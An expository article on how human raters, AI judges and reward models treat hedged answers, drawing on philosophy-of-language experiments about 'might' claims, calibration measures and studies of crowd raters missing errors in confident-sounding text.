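# How human raters and reward models judge hedged AI answers, and what training on their ratings does to expressed uncertainty

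## What a hedged answer says and what a rater can be asked about it

Hedging means using words that mark doubt about a claim, such as "maybe", "I think" or "I'm not sure, but". People hedge constantly, and so do large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Companies train these models partly on ratings of their answers, some from paid human raters and the rest from other AI systems, so how raters treat hedges can affect whether a model expresses its uncertainty.

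How a rater treats a hedge depends a good deal on how the rater understands the task. "Is this answer good?" can mean several things, and the same hedged answer can rate well under one meaning and poorly under another.

### One question and four answers

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) uses the example question "What is the capital of Mauritania?", to which the correct answer is Nouakchott. The answer "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott" contains a strengthener, wording that marks certainty. "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" contains a weakener, wording that marks doubt. From here on, "hedge" always means a weakener. "It's Nouakchott" contains neither and is a plain statement. The claim inside a hedged answer, here that the capital is Nouakchott, is the embedded claim.

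Now let the speaker get it wrong as well, and name Nouadhibou, another large Mauritanian city. That makes four answers:

- C, correct and plain: "It's Nouakchott."
- C+U, correct and hedged: "I'm not sure, but I think it's Nouakchott."
- I+U, incorrect and hedged: "I'm not sure, but I think it's Nouadhibou."
- I, incorrect and plain: "It's Nouadhibou."

The labels come from *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), which proposes that an automated rater competent at the task should rank the answers C ≥ C+U ≥ I+U ≥ I.

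### Is it true?

A rater can check the embedded claim in an atlas. It is true in C and C+U and false in I+U and I, regardless of the hedge. It is harder for a rater to say whether the whole answer, including the hedge, is true.

When asked for the capital of Mauritania, which is Nouakchott, an AI may answer "It might be Nouadhibou." Philosophers disagree about what a speaker asserts with such a sentence. On the view that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* treats as standard, the speaker claims only that some body of information doesn't rule out Nouadhibou, which can be true even though the capital is Nouakchott. But philosophers dispute whose information counts. In one of the encyclopedia's dialogues, Katie says that Laura might be in the living room. Julia, who knows that Laura left for Hungary that morning, answers "No", and Katie concedes that she was wrong.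 Katie's claim was false if Julia's information counts, but if only Katie's own does, it was true and she had nothing to take back. A rater with an answer key is in Julia's position, so the grade for "It might be Nouadhibou" depends on whether the rater's information counts too.

On a rival view, "might" signals reduced confidence in a claim without changing the claim itself. Suppose a man has forgotten his grandmother's travel plans and says that she might be in Venezuela, when she is in Brazil. On this view, the only proposition he has expressed is false, yet he appears to have said nothing wrong. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the view can reply that his remark seems fine because it is sincere, not because it is true. Whichever view is right, a rater's mark of "true" on a hedged answer doesn't alone show whether the rater was judging the accuracy of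 the claim or the speaker's sincerity.

Julia's "No" is also ambiguous. She may be calling Katie's statement false, or she may only be refusing to accept it because she has better information. Rejecting a claim is different from judging it false, though people often use the same word for both.

### Was the doubt warranted?

Checking the answer in an atlas doesn't show whether the speaker's doubt fits what they knew. A student who half remembers two Mauritanian cities and picks one as the capital has good reason to say "I'm not sure", whichever she picks. A Mauritanian diplomat who says the same about Nouakchott is understating what he knows, although his answer is correct. An answer without doubt can also misrepresent what the speaker knows. If the student says "It's Nouakchott" without qualification, she presents a lucky guess as knowledge.

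Researchers often use consistency as a stand-in for what a language model knows. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) equates a model's confidence in an assertion with the rate at which fresh responses from the model would not contradict it. If a model is asked the Mauritania question ten times and answers Nouakchott six times and other cities four times, its confidence in Nouakchott is about 60%. Decisiveness is how certain the assertion sounds to a reader. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) proposes calling a response faithful when decisiveness matches confidence for every assertion in it. A response can contain several assertions, as in the paper's example, which states flatly that Barack Obama is an American politician and then hedges the year of his birth.

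A faithful answer can still be wrong. If a model answers "Nouadhibou" ten times out of ten, a plain "It's Nouadhibou" matches its internal state, even if Nouadhibou is the wrong answer. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call such errors "honest mistakes" and hold that only more knowledge can fix them.

### Would you rely on it?

A reader who doesn't know the capital can use the answer as it stands or look it up. Zhou and colleagues built a trivia game around this choice. The player sees a question about a country's capital and a response from an imaginary AI agent, then chooses to rely on the response or check later. In the scored rounds, relying on the response earns one point if the agent is right and loses one if it is wrong, and looking it up scores zero.

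If the chance that the agent is right is p, relying on its answer earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, points on average. This is above zero when p is more than one half, so a sensible player would rely on an answer with a 60% chance of being right. If the penalty for a wrong answer rises to three points, as might suit a question about a drug dose, the average becomes p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3, and the player should rely only when p is above 75%. The 60% answer is then no longer worth using because the reader has more to lose, even though the answer, its truth and the speaker's doubt haven't changed.

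A reader can accept a reply without relying on it. For example, they might welcome "I'm not sure, but I think it's Nouakchott" as an honest and useful lead and still check an atlas.

### What a single score hides

Suppose that the half-informed student gave all four answers, guessing each time, and that the reader is someone who doesn't know the capital, uses plain answers as they come and checks hedged ones. The verdicts then look like this:

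| Answer | Is the embedded claim true? | Does the wording fit the speaker's doubt? | Would this reader rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Yes | No | Yes |
| C+U | Yes | Yes | No |
| I+U | No | Yes | No |
| I | No | No | Yes |

No two columns match. If each "yes" earns one point, C and C+U get two points each, and I+U and I get one each. Hedging doesn't change the total, because it gains a point for candour and loses one for reliance. If reliance counts double, as it might for a rater in a hurry, C scores three, C+U and I both score two, and I+U scores one, so a correct hedged answer ties with an unhedged wrong one. If candour counts double instead, C+U leads with three, and C ties with I+U at two. The weights are only illustrative, but raters who give one overall score must weigh these things somehow, and they rarely write down how.

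Researchers can record these verdicts separately. In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) had annotators rate each chatbot answer on the confidence of its wording and on its correctness. Confidence had three levels (the chatbot admits it doesn't know, expresses uncertainty or answers confidently), and correctness had four, from absurd to fully right. With an extra label for replies that ignore the question, this gives thirteen classes, so hedged correct answers and hedged wrong answers fall into different classes. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) also measures acceptance, and records it separately from apparent confidence and a correctness rating.

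### Calibration, and why one answer can't show it

We can test a speaker's stated confidence without access to their mind by checking how often their answers are correct. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, if it gives ten answers with 70% confidence each, about seven should be right. With a sample this small, even a perfectly calibrated model will often get six or eight. But if it gave a thousand such answers and only five hundred were right, it would clearly be overconfident.

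Researchers usually summarize the mismatch as an expected calibration error. They group the answers by stated confidence, find the gap between each group's average confidence and the share of its answers that are correct, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 70% confidence and gets five right, then gives ten at 90% and gets nine right. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the error is 0.1.

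Mielke and colleagues extended the idea to words. A model is linguistically calibrated when the confidence its wording expresses matches the likelihood that its answers are correct. If "probably" conveys 70% confidence, about seven in ten of the answers a model introduces with "probably" should be correct.

Someone first has to decide how much confidence "probably" conveys. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had five annotators score each of 10,000 model-written expressions of uncertainty from 0 to 100. They discarded unreliable scores, kept the expressions that still had at least three, and averaged those scores. But an average can hide disagreement between readers. A hedge that everyone reads as roughly 60% could get the same average as one that half read as 30% and half as 90%. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*,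 Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) try to fix this by representing the confidence in a phrase as a distribution of perceived probabilities, with one quantity for the average reading and another for how closely readers agree.

A well-calibrated system can also hedge uselessly. Yona and colleagues describe one that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, meaning that its confidence doesn't help separate good answers from bad ones. A model that opens every reply with "I'm not sure, but" does the same thing in words. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) distinguishes calibration from faithfulness. Calibration compares confidence with the facts, while faithfulness compares the wording with the model's internal confidence. The model that returns Nouadhibou ten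 times out of ten, and states it plainly, is faithful but badly overconfident.

Calibration is a property of a large set of answers, but a rater usually sees only one answer, or two side by side. If an answer says "I'm 70% sure it's Nouakchott" and Nouakchott is correct, the rater still can't tell whether 70% was the right figure. The doubt can even look superfluous to a rater with the answer key, yet a perfectly calibrated speaker who claims 70% confidence will be right about seven times in ten, and the doubt will be a useful warning the other three times. Faithfulness is a property of a single answer, but checking it takes repeated samples from the model, which the rater doesn't have. A rater can therefore check the answer against a reference and report whether they would rely on it, but can mostly only guess whether the doubt was warranted.

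### How ratings become training

Developers usually collect ratings for training as preference data. Each record holds a prompt, the answer a rater preferred and the one the rater rejected. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, cautions that these labels are not ground truth like the answers in a mathematics dataset. People make them under instructions and time pressure, and two reasonable annotators may disagree. A further difficulty with hedges is that a bare comparison doesn't record the reason for the rater's choice. If one rater picks C over C+U because she could use it straight away, and another does so because he thought the doubt was insincere, the two records are identical.

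To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that links the scores of two answers to the chance that a rater prefers one of them:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), so scores of 3 and 1 predict the same choices as scores of 103 and 101. The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate scores from raters' choices. If raters choose C over C+U in 73% of comparisons, the best-fitting scores put C one point ahead, regardless of why the raters preferred it.

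A reward model is a language model that developers have adapted to output a single score for a prompt and an answer. Training adjusts it until the answers that raters preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected, with a penalty that grows the more the model favours the rejected answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the result "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". The comparisons don't determine the scores for kinds of answer they didn't cover.

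Lambert describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect preference data and fit a reward model to it. Finally, they let the language model produce answers, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The adjustment favours whatever raises the score, so if hedged answers score lower than plain ones for reasons that no rater could defend, that difference still affects training. Lambert warns that developers can over-optimise against a proxy such as the reward model, and they add constraints to limit the damage.

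An AI judge is a language model prompted to grade an answer or compare two. Developers use AI judges to evaluate models and to produce preference data much more cheaply than people can, though Lambert reports that leading laboratories still value human data. A standard reward model has one output, and its standards are implicit in the comparisons it was trained on. A judge works from written instructions, so whoever writes them can ask for a verdict on the embedded claim alone, or for separate verdicts on truth, doubt and reliance. Even then, the hedge may affect the judge's verdict on truth.

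## Experiments on human speakers: rejecting a claim without calling it false

Hedges also complicate how people judge whether a statement is true, and philosophers of language have run experiments to find out how. Most of this work concerns the word "might". The researchers gave ordinary speakers a short story in which someone says that something might be so, told them that it wasn't, and asked what they thought of the remark. Like the student who says "It might be Nouadhibou", the speaker in the story has hedged a claim that is wrong.

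### Fat Tony might be dead

For *Modal disagreements*, Khoo (2015) recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each read two stories. In the first, a control, Beth has just had a phone call from her friend Jim. She thinks he called from his house and tells a coworker, "Jim is at home right now." In fact, Jim is still in his office down the hall. In the second story, a mobster named Fat Tony fakes his own death and plants convincing evidence that he was murdered at the docks. Several forensic experts conclude that he is dead. Smith, a more cautious expert, says, "Fat Tony might be dead." The participants knew that he was alive.

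Khoo randomly divided the participants into two groups. One group rated how far they agreed that what the speaker said was false. The other rated whether they would answer the speaker with something like "No, Jim is actually working in his office right now" or "No, Fat Tony is alive. He faked his death." Both groups used a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree), with 4 as the midpoint. The average ratings were:

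| What the speaker said | Would answer "No, ..." | Agree that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| "Jim is at home right now" | 5.60 | 6.10 |
| "Fat Tony might be dead" | 5.03 | 2.42 |

The half-point difference for Jim is small enough to be chance. The difference for Fat Tony is 2.61 points, about one and a half standard deviations of the ratings, and chance is very unlikely to produce one that large. People were nearly as willing to say "No" to Smith as to Beth, but they generally called only Beth's claim false.

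Some philosophers had argued that if a well-informed listener naturally says "No" to a "might" claim, the listener must think the claim false, and a theory of "might" has to explain why. Khoo's result undercuts the inference from saying "No" to thinking the claim false. Anyone who treats a rater's rejection of a hedged answer as a judgment that the answer is false makes the same inference.

### What the "No" refuses

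Khoo starts with a believer who asserts that God exists. An atheist disagrees because he thinks the assertion is false. An agnostic doesn't think the assertion or its denial is false, but she also disagrees, because she won't accept the assertion.

In ordinary conversation, people often reject a claim without calling it false. Two people wonder whether the bank is open on a Saturday, and one says that it is. The other can sensibly reply, "No, the bank might be open today," because it may be a national holiday and neither of them knows. But if she replies, "That's false, the bank might be open today," she seems to contradict herself. In another of Khoo's examples, one person says that Jim ate some of the cookies, and the other replies, "No, he ate all of the cookies." She agrees that he ate some but objects to the suggestion that he left any.

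To explain these replies, Khoo builds on the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's theory of conversation. In this theory, people who are talking share a common ground, the set of things they all take for granted for the purposes of the conversation. Asserting something means proposing to add it to the common ground. Khoo adds that accepting an assertion means doing one's part to take it for granted, provided that the others do the same, and that "No" announces a refusal to do so. People also say "No" to orders and attempted kisses, which can't be false. In the bank example, the second speaker refuses to take it for granted that the bank is open because she doesn't know whether it is.

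A speaker who makes a "might" claim is proposing something different. When Smith says that Fat Tony might be dead, he is asking the others not to take it for granted that Fat Tony is alive. A listener who knows that Fat Tony is alive wants everyone to take that for granted, so she has a reason to refuse, whether or not she thinks Smith's claim is true. Khoo presents this as a tendency of "might" claims, with exceptions.

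The account applies easily to the Mauritania question. A reader who knows the capital has a reason to say "No" to "It might be Nouadhibou", because she wants to rule Nouadhibou out. More surprisingly, she may also have a reason to say "No" to "It might be Nouakchott". "Might" suggests room for doubt, much as "some" suggests "not all" in the cookie example, and she can reject that suggestion by saying, "No, it *is* Nouakchott." If people do this, a knowledgeable rater could reject a hedged right answer without thinking any of it false. This is only an extrapolation from Khoo's theory. His experiment can't test it because Smith's embedded claim is wrong. The other experiments in this section can't test it either, because their hedged claims are all wrong, or probably wrong, given what the better-informed person knows.

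### Taking a "might" back

Khoo took the Fat Tony case from *Epistemic modals and context* (Knobe and Yalcin, 2014), which reports four experiments testing a prediction that relativism makes about "might". Relativism and contextualism disagree about whose information determines whether a "might" claim is true. According to contextualism, it is the information available where someone utters the claim. Smith's claim is then true, because the evidence he had seen left open that Fat Tony was dead. According to relativism, it is the information of whoever is assessing the claim. In its simplest form, relativism implies that people who know that Fat Tony is alive should call Smith's claim false.

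In Knobe and Yalcin's first experiment, 130 participants read about two experts discussing the evidence on television. Expert A says that Fat Tony is dead, and Expert B says that he might be. Each participant rated one sentence that called one of the remarks true or false. Participants tended to agree that Expert B's remark was true and to disagree that it was false. Beddor and Egan (2018), in *Might do better*, put average agreement on the seven-point scale at about 5 for "true" and about 2 for "false". This pattern is close to the opposite of what simple relativism implies.

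In the second experiment, Fat Tony himself judged the experts' claims while watching the programme from his safehouse, and 123 participants rated their agreement with him. Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell report the averages from the original data in *Norm Conflicts and Epistemic Modals*. When Fat Tony called Expert B's "might" claim true, agreement averaged 4.86, and when he called it false, it averaged 3.19. For Expert A's plain statement, the averages were 2.03 for "true" and 6.77 for "false". Participants still leaned towards "true" for the hedged claim, but less firmly than in the first experiment.

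Knobe and Yalcin's third experiment, with 82 participants, examined speakers taking back their own claims rather than judgments of whether a claim was true. New evidence shows that Fat Tony is alive, and both experts say, "I was wrong." Participants strongly agreed that Expert A was right to say so (an average of 6.53), but the average for Expert B was 4.04, almost exactly the midpoint of the scale.

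The fourth experiment is the closest to Khoo's. Its 159 participants read about Sally, who has no way of knowing where Joe is but says either "Joe might be in Boston" or "Joe is in Boston," depending on the version. George then gets an email from Joe and tells Sally that Joe is in Berkeley. Some participants rated whether it would be appropriate for Sally to take back what she said, for instance with "Ok, scratch that". The rest rated whether it was false. The two groups gave practically the same ratings for the plain statement. For the "might" claim, according to Beddor and Egan, agreement averaged above 5 for taking it back and about 3 for calling it false.

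Knobe and Yalcin suggest that a speaker who takes back a "might" claim is undoing its effect on the conversation. Sally had kept Boston open as a possibility, and now she rules it out. That would also explain why "scratch that" seemed more fitting than "I was wrong", since a speaker admits an error only with "I was wrong". But the two phrases were tested in different experiments with different stories, so the wording may not explain the difference.

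People may also think a retraction is appropriate without thinking it is required. In *Falsity and Retraction*, Marques (2024) reran a Knobe and Yalcin experiment with American English speakers, asking whether retraction was required instead of whether it was appropriate. She then asked Spanish speakers in Spain about falsity and about whether retraction was appropriate or required. She concludes that speakers tend to see retraction as fitting but don't agree that it is required, so Sally's "scratch that" is closer to a helpful update than to an admission of fault.

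### How far Khoo's comparison can be trusted

Different people answered Khoo's two questions, so the gap is between two group averages. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much to begin with, but we can't tell from the averages how many individuals would both say "No" to Smith and decline to call his claim false. Asking everyone both questions would give that number, but people who have just said "No" may feel they must also call the claim false to be consistent.

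The wording of the rejection question is a more serious worry. Participants rated a reply that said "No" but also told Smith that Fat Tony was alive and had faked his death. Someone investigating the case would want Smith to know that, so some of the agreement may reflect a wish to pass on the news. Khoo could have checked this by offering a second reply, such as "Actually, Fat Tony is alive", which corrects Smith without rejecting his remark. Knobe and Yalcin's fourth experiment avoids the problem because George gives the correct fact in the story itself, which every participant reads, but it measures retraction rather than rejection.

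Beddor and Egan discuss a rival explanation, that people who say "No" to a "might" claim may be rejecting only the claim embedded in it. Suppose someone says, "I heard that Sarah will come to the party," and a friend answers, "No!" The friend is probably denying that Sarah will come, not that the speaker heard it. If people treat "might" in the same way, "No, Fat Tony is alive" rejects the embedded claim that he is dead. Khoo's participants would then have been judging the embedded claim when they answered one question and the whole sentence when they answered the other. His ratings fit this explanation as well as they fit his own. Under either explanation, a "No" to a hedged claim is poor evidence that the person thinks the whole sentence false. But the explanations differ on what the "No" does show. If the rival is right, it shows that the person thinks the embedded claim false, and someone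 who knows the right answer would have no reason to say "No" to a hedged version of it.

Finally, Khoo used one story with "might" and one without, and the stories differ in other ways. Smith is a careful expert who has seen planted evidence, while Beth has misjudged where a phone call came from. Participants may have judged Smith more leniently because he was careful. Everyone also answered the question about Jim first. The Boston story is again better designed, because its two versions differ only in Sally's sentence. It shows a similar gap between withdrawing a claim and calling it false. There is therefore more support for the general finding, that a "might" claim can be out of place in a conversation without seeming false to people, than for the exact size of Khoo's gap.

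### Divided verdicts

Khoo and Phillips (2018), in *New Horizons for a Theory of Epistemic Modals*, found signs that people don't share a settled view of "might" claims, which these averages could obscure. They told 240 participants that police were investigating a rumour that Fat Tony had died at the docks. Inspector A had examined evidence there that suggested he did, and Inspector B had seen security footage that proved he didn't. In one version, the two inspectors separately watched their chief say on television that Fat Tony "could have died at the docks". A said that the claim was true and B said that it was false. Participants then rated whether at least one of the inspectors' claims must be false.

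Inspectors A and B gave opposite verdicts on the chief's hedged remark, but agreement that one of them must be wrong averaged only 4.65, according to figures reported by Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell. The average was 5.89 when the chief said flatly that Fat Tony had died there. In another version, the inspectors made the opposing claims themselves, and agreement averaged 4.13 with "could" and "couldn't" and 6.03 with plain statements. Khoo and Phillips checked that people understood the question by having the inspectors talk about themselves. When A said that he had served on the force for twenty years and B said that he himself had not, the average fell to 2.64, as it should, because both can be right.

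Neither of the simple theories explains the chief's case. According to contextualism, his claim is about the information available to him, so A and B can't both be right about it. According to relativism, the claim's truth can vary between assessors, but any one assessor, including a participant, should still find that one of the inspectors is wrong.

An average near the midpoint can mean that most people were unsure or that they split into opposing groups. Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell reanalysed the data of Khoo and Phillips and of Knobe and Yalcin and found a split. For the hedged claims, some participants agreed with the statement put to them and others disagreed, while for plain statements most people were on the same side. So an average of 4.65 can come from one group that is sure the inspectors conflict and another that is sure they don't.

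Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell then sorted people by which of three readings of "might" they use. A statement by Anthony Fauci, the American infectious-disease official, shows how the readings differ. In March 2020 he said that the drug hydroxychloroquine might be effective against Covid-19, but by July he had concluded from the randomized trials that it wasn't. For a contextualist, his March statement was true and remains true, because it fitted what was known at the time. For a relativist, it was true in March but no longer true in July. For an objectivist, a category the two researchers added, it was never true, because its truth depends on the full facts. Fauci wasn't at fault for saying it on any of the three readings.

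Their first experiment had 540 participants after exclusions. Each read twelve scenarios with times attached. In one, Jed, who has poor eyesight, sees a man approaching a coffee shop. At 14:10 he says that the man might be Fred. At 14:12 a security worker with a close-up camera view sees that the man can't be Fred, who has a scar on his face. Participants said whether Jed was justified, whether his statement was true at 14:10, whether it was true at 14:12, and whether it and the security worker's statement could both be true. They then had to commit to one of the three readings by judging three imaginary participants, each of whom had given answers that matched a different reading.

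Some participants changed their verdict with the new information, as relativism describes. Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell present this as some of the first evidence of its kind. Participants could also distinguish whether a statement was true from whether the speaker was justified in making it. This suggests that raters may be able to judge truth and warranted doubt separately, at least when the questions are asked separately and the story states what the speaker knew. On average, participants showed no strong preference for a rule that speakers must retract a "might" claim once it turns out to be wrong. Two conscientious people can therefore give the same hedged claim opposite marks because they understand "might" differently, and paying closer attention to the facts won't resolve their disagreement.

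### What the listener wants to know

Beddor and Egan found that people can also judge the same words differently depending on why someone is asking. In their version of the story, a forensic expert says, "Fat Tony might be dead." A week later, a detective repeats this to someone who knows that Fat Tony is alive, and asks, "Is what he said true?" Some participants read that the detective was looking for a murderer and wanted to know whether Fat Tony could be the man. The others read that the police wanted to know whether the expert's investigation was competent. Participants then chose the reply they thought was correct. When the detective was looking for the murderer, 59% chose "No, it's not", compared with 33% when the expert's competence was at issue.

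They ran the same comparison with other remarks, each with 104 to 229 participants in the analysis. The table gives the share who chose "false" or "not true".

| Remark | Listener wants the fact | Listener wants to check the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| "Accuphine might cure you" | 85% | 67% |
| "Fat Tony might be dead" | 59% | 33% |
| "Fat Tony is probably dead" | 69% | 53% |
| "You probably don't have strep throat" | 74% | 39% |
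| The same, with the reply "No, what she said isn't true" | 73% | 17% |

In the first row, a doctor mentions a new drug. The trial results, which aren't out yet, show that the drug doesn't work and would probably harm the patient. Even when the patient only wanted to know whether his doctor was good at his job, two thirds of participants called the remark false. Beddor and Egan suspect that the danger made it hard for people to ignore whether the drug works. In a separate check with the Fat Tony story, people could mostly tell what the detective wanted to know.

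These figures limit what we can conclude from Khoo's 2.42. His story gives no reason for asking whether Smith's claim is false, and Beddor and Egan propose that people without a clear purpose tend to judge the speaker charitably, by what the speaker knew. When a listener needs the fact, many people switch to the listener's information and call the hedged claim untrue. On Beddor and Egan's account, a person who says "No" always goes by their own information, so people can keep rejecting a claim even when their judgment of its truth changes. None of their experiments asked about rejection, so they didn't test this part.

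A person marking "It might be Nouadhibou" against an answer key is like the detective who wants to find the murderer, while a person judging whether the speaker answered sensibly given what they knew is like the police reviewing the expert. In the table, this change of purpose shifts the share of "not true" verdicts by 16 to 56 percentage points. The largest gap, from the strep throat story, probably overstates the effect. When the patient wants to check on his doctor, participants also read that a colleague has reviewed her tests and found no mistake, which comes close to telling them to answer in her favour.

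### "Probably", "I think" and hedged forecasts

"Might" claims only that something isn't ruled out, and chatbots and people often use stronger hedges, such as "probably" or "I think". In experiments using the Fat Tony story, more people called "Fat Tony is probably dead" untrue than "Fat Tony might be dead", whichever purpose the listener had (69% against 59%, and 53% against 33%). They did so even though the listener in the "probably" version knew only that Fat Tony was likely to be alive. Perhaps the more confidence a hedge conveys, the more people treat it like a plain statement. But separate groups of participants read the two remarks, and Beddor and Egan point out that some participants may have thought the evidence at the docks was too weak to justify "probably".

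The strep throat story removes that doubt by giving numbers, and is also a good test of how people judge a forecast. A doctor's initial test shows a 75% chance that John doesn't have strep throat. She tells him that he probably doesn't have it, but that they should take a throat culture to be safe. Two days later the culture shows a 90% chance that he does. When John wants to know whether he needs antibiotics and asks another doctor whether the first doctor's statement is true, 74% of participants say that it isn't.

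Yet the first doctor's "probably" was well calibrated because it matched her evidence, even though about one in four such patients will turn out to have strep. People who need to decide about antibiotics mostly call her statement untrue anyway, before anyone knows for certain that John is ill.

Beddor and Egan used this case to argue that people aren't simply denying the embedded claim. The second doctor can't be sure that John has strep, so he is in no position to deny that John is free of it. But a 90% chance is enough for many people to say flatly that someone is ill, and a participant who reasons this way could still be answering whether John has strep.

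There is much less evidence about "I think," since none of these experiments used it. Khoo does mention a related exchange. If one person says, "I think it's likely to rain," it sounds odd for another to reply, "No, I think it's not likely to rain." The first speaker has reported her own opinion, and someone else's different opinion is no reason to reject that report. The reply "No, it isn't going to rain," which is about the weather itself, sounds much better.

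The same may hold for "I'm not sure, but I think it's Nouadhibou". Taken literally, the sentence is true as long as the speaker does think so, but people who ask for a capital city rarely want to know what the speaker thinks. A listener who says "No" is most likely rejecting the claim about Mauritania's capital. If so, people may call a wrong "I think" answer false more readily than a wrong "might" answer, which would shrink the gap that Khoo found. A simple test would have Sally say "I think Joe is in Boston" in the Boston story and ask separate groups to rate a bare "No", a correction without a "No", and the statement that what she said is false.

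## Experiments in which people judge or rely on hedged AI answers

Participants in Khoo's Fat Tony experiments knew that Fat Tony was alive and judged a speaker who didn't know this, so they learned nothing new about him from the word "might". Someone who asks a chatbot for the capital of Mauritania usually doesn't know the answer, and the chatbot's wording may be their only clue to whether it is right. They have good reason to take "I'm not sure" as a sign that the answer may be wrong. Paid raters fall between these two groups, since some have an answer key and others have to check the facts themselves, often in a hurry.

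### Finding errors in cautious and assertive answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether the tone of an answer changes how many errors people find in it. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and explain how to do things. To vary the tone, they added an instruction that the raters never saw. They told the models either to answer cautiously and uncertainly, as if they didn't know the topic, or to answer assertively and persuasively, as if they knew it very well. They also tested instructions to use simple or complex language, and a baseline with no added instruction.

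Three groups of crowd workers then rated the answers. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and another scored how assertive and how complex each answer was. The third looked for several kinds of error, including factual ones, and was told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. To estimate how many errors there really were, the three authors carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows how often the crowd workers and the authors found a factual error.

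| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers found the most factual errors in cautious answers and the fewest in assertive ones, while the authors found the reverse. The authors' error rate was about eleven times the crowd's for assertive answers, but less than twice the crowd's for cautious ones.

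Crowd workers reported fewer errors than the authors did, even in the cautious answers. Their main problem was therefore missing errors, especially in confident prose, rather than marking too many hedged answers as wrong. But the rates don't show whether the crowd workers and the authors marked the same answers, so some of the 7.1% that the crowd marked could be accurate answers that merely sounded doubtful.

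The authors' own error rates are also rough. If they divided the 300 answers evenly among the five versions, they marked about 60 of each. Their rates for cautious and baseline answers would then come from about six and twelve answers with errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The authors suggest that the cautious answers had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. This is plausible, but the difference may not be real. Chance is less likely to explain the gap for assertive answers, where the authors found errors in about one in four and the crowd in about one in fifty.

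The crowd workers probably didn't check many facts. They received £0.60 for each pair of answers, and the median worker earned more than £13 an hour, so that worker spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time they had to read the request and both answers and check each answer for seven kinds of error. Few people could also look up every fact in a recipe or a product description, and a worker who can't check the facts may rely on how sure the answer sounds.

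Workers also found it hard to judge one quality of an answer separately from the rest. In an earlier experiment with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues included some that belonged to a different request, to test whether workers were paying attention. The instructions told workers to judge facts regardless of the request, so an accurate recipe for sloe gin should have counted as accurate even if the user had asked for something else. Yet workers marked the misplaced answers as containing more factual errors and more self-contradictions. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression first and let it influence their other marks. If so, a hedge that makes an answer seem poor could raise its count of factual errors, even if no rater has decided that the claim is false.

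The earlier experiment also compared the errors marked by one group with the quality scores given by another. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. This could lower the scores of hedged answers, because a very cautious answer can look like a refusal. In the second experiment, the cautious instruction raised the share of answers that workers marked as refusals from 3.5% to 24%. The table above excludes those answers.

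Cautious answers also received the lowest quality scores. Across the answers, assertiveness and quality had a strong correlation of 0.68, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation doesn't show how much adding a hedge to an otherwise identical answer would change its score. Workers scored assertiveness by judging how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and good answers tend to be persuasive. The instruction to be cautious also changed the content of the models' answers. One model replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater who wanted sloe gin could reasonably mark that down, however it was worded. Hosking and colleagues say the direction of cause is hard to determine.

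### Judging with the right answer in view

A cleaner test is to add a hedge to an answer and change nothing else. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) does this mainly to test AI judges, but it includes a small check on people. The researchers took two AI systems' answers to factual questions and had OpenAI's GPT-4o add a hedge or a strengthener to each answer without changing its claim. They then checked the results by hand. Nine crowd workers, recruited through a university's online community, judged 100 answers each. Three saw the plain versions, three the strengthened versions and three the hedged versions.

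The workers' verdicts were right for 87.3% of the plain answers, 87.3% of the strengthened answers and 87.0% of the hedged ones. With three people each judging 100 answers, the 0.3-point difference is one judgement out of 300. The researchers conclude that people judged the answers on correctness and weren't swayed by the wording.

These raters had a different task from Hosking and colleagues' raters, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. The nine workers saw a reference answer, labelled "Golden Answer", next to each answer they judged. They were told to decide whether the two matched and not to search for anything. One question asked who wrote the song "It's Gonna Take a Lot of Love". The reference answer was Neil Young, and the AI answer named Randy Newman and Neil Young as co-writers. How confident the AI sounded doesn't help a rater decide whether that counts as a match.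 Hosking's workers had no reference answer, so they could treat tone as evidence about facts they hadn't checked.

The reference answer could therefore explain why wording mattered in one experiment and not in the other. We can't be sure, because the experiments also used different kinds of answers. In Hosking's experiment, the models wrote long texts in a cautious or assertive style from the start, while the other team used mostly short factual answers with a phrase added. A direct test would be to give the same hedged answers to two groups of raters, one with a reference answer and one without.

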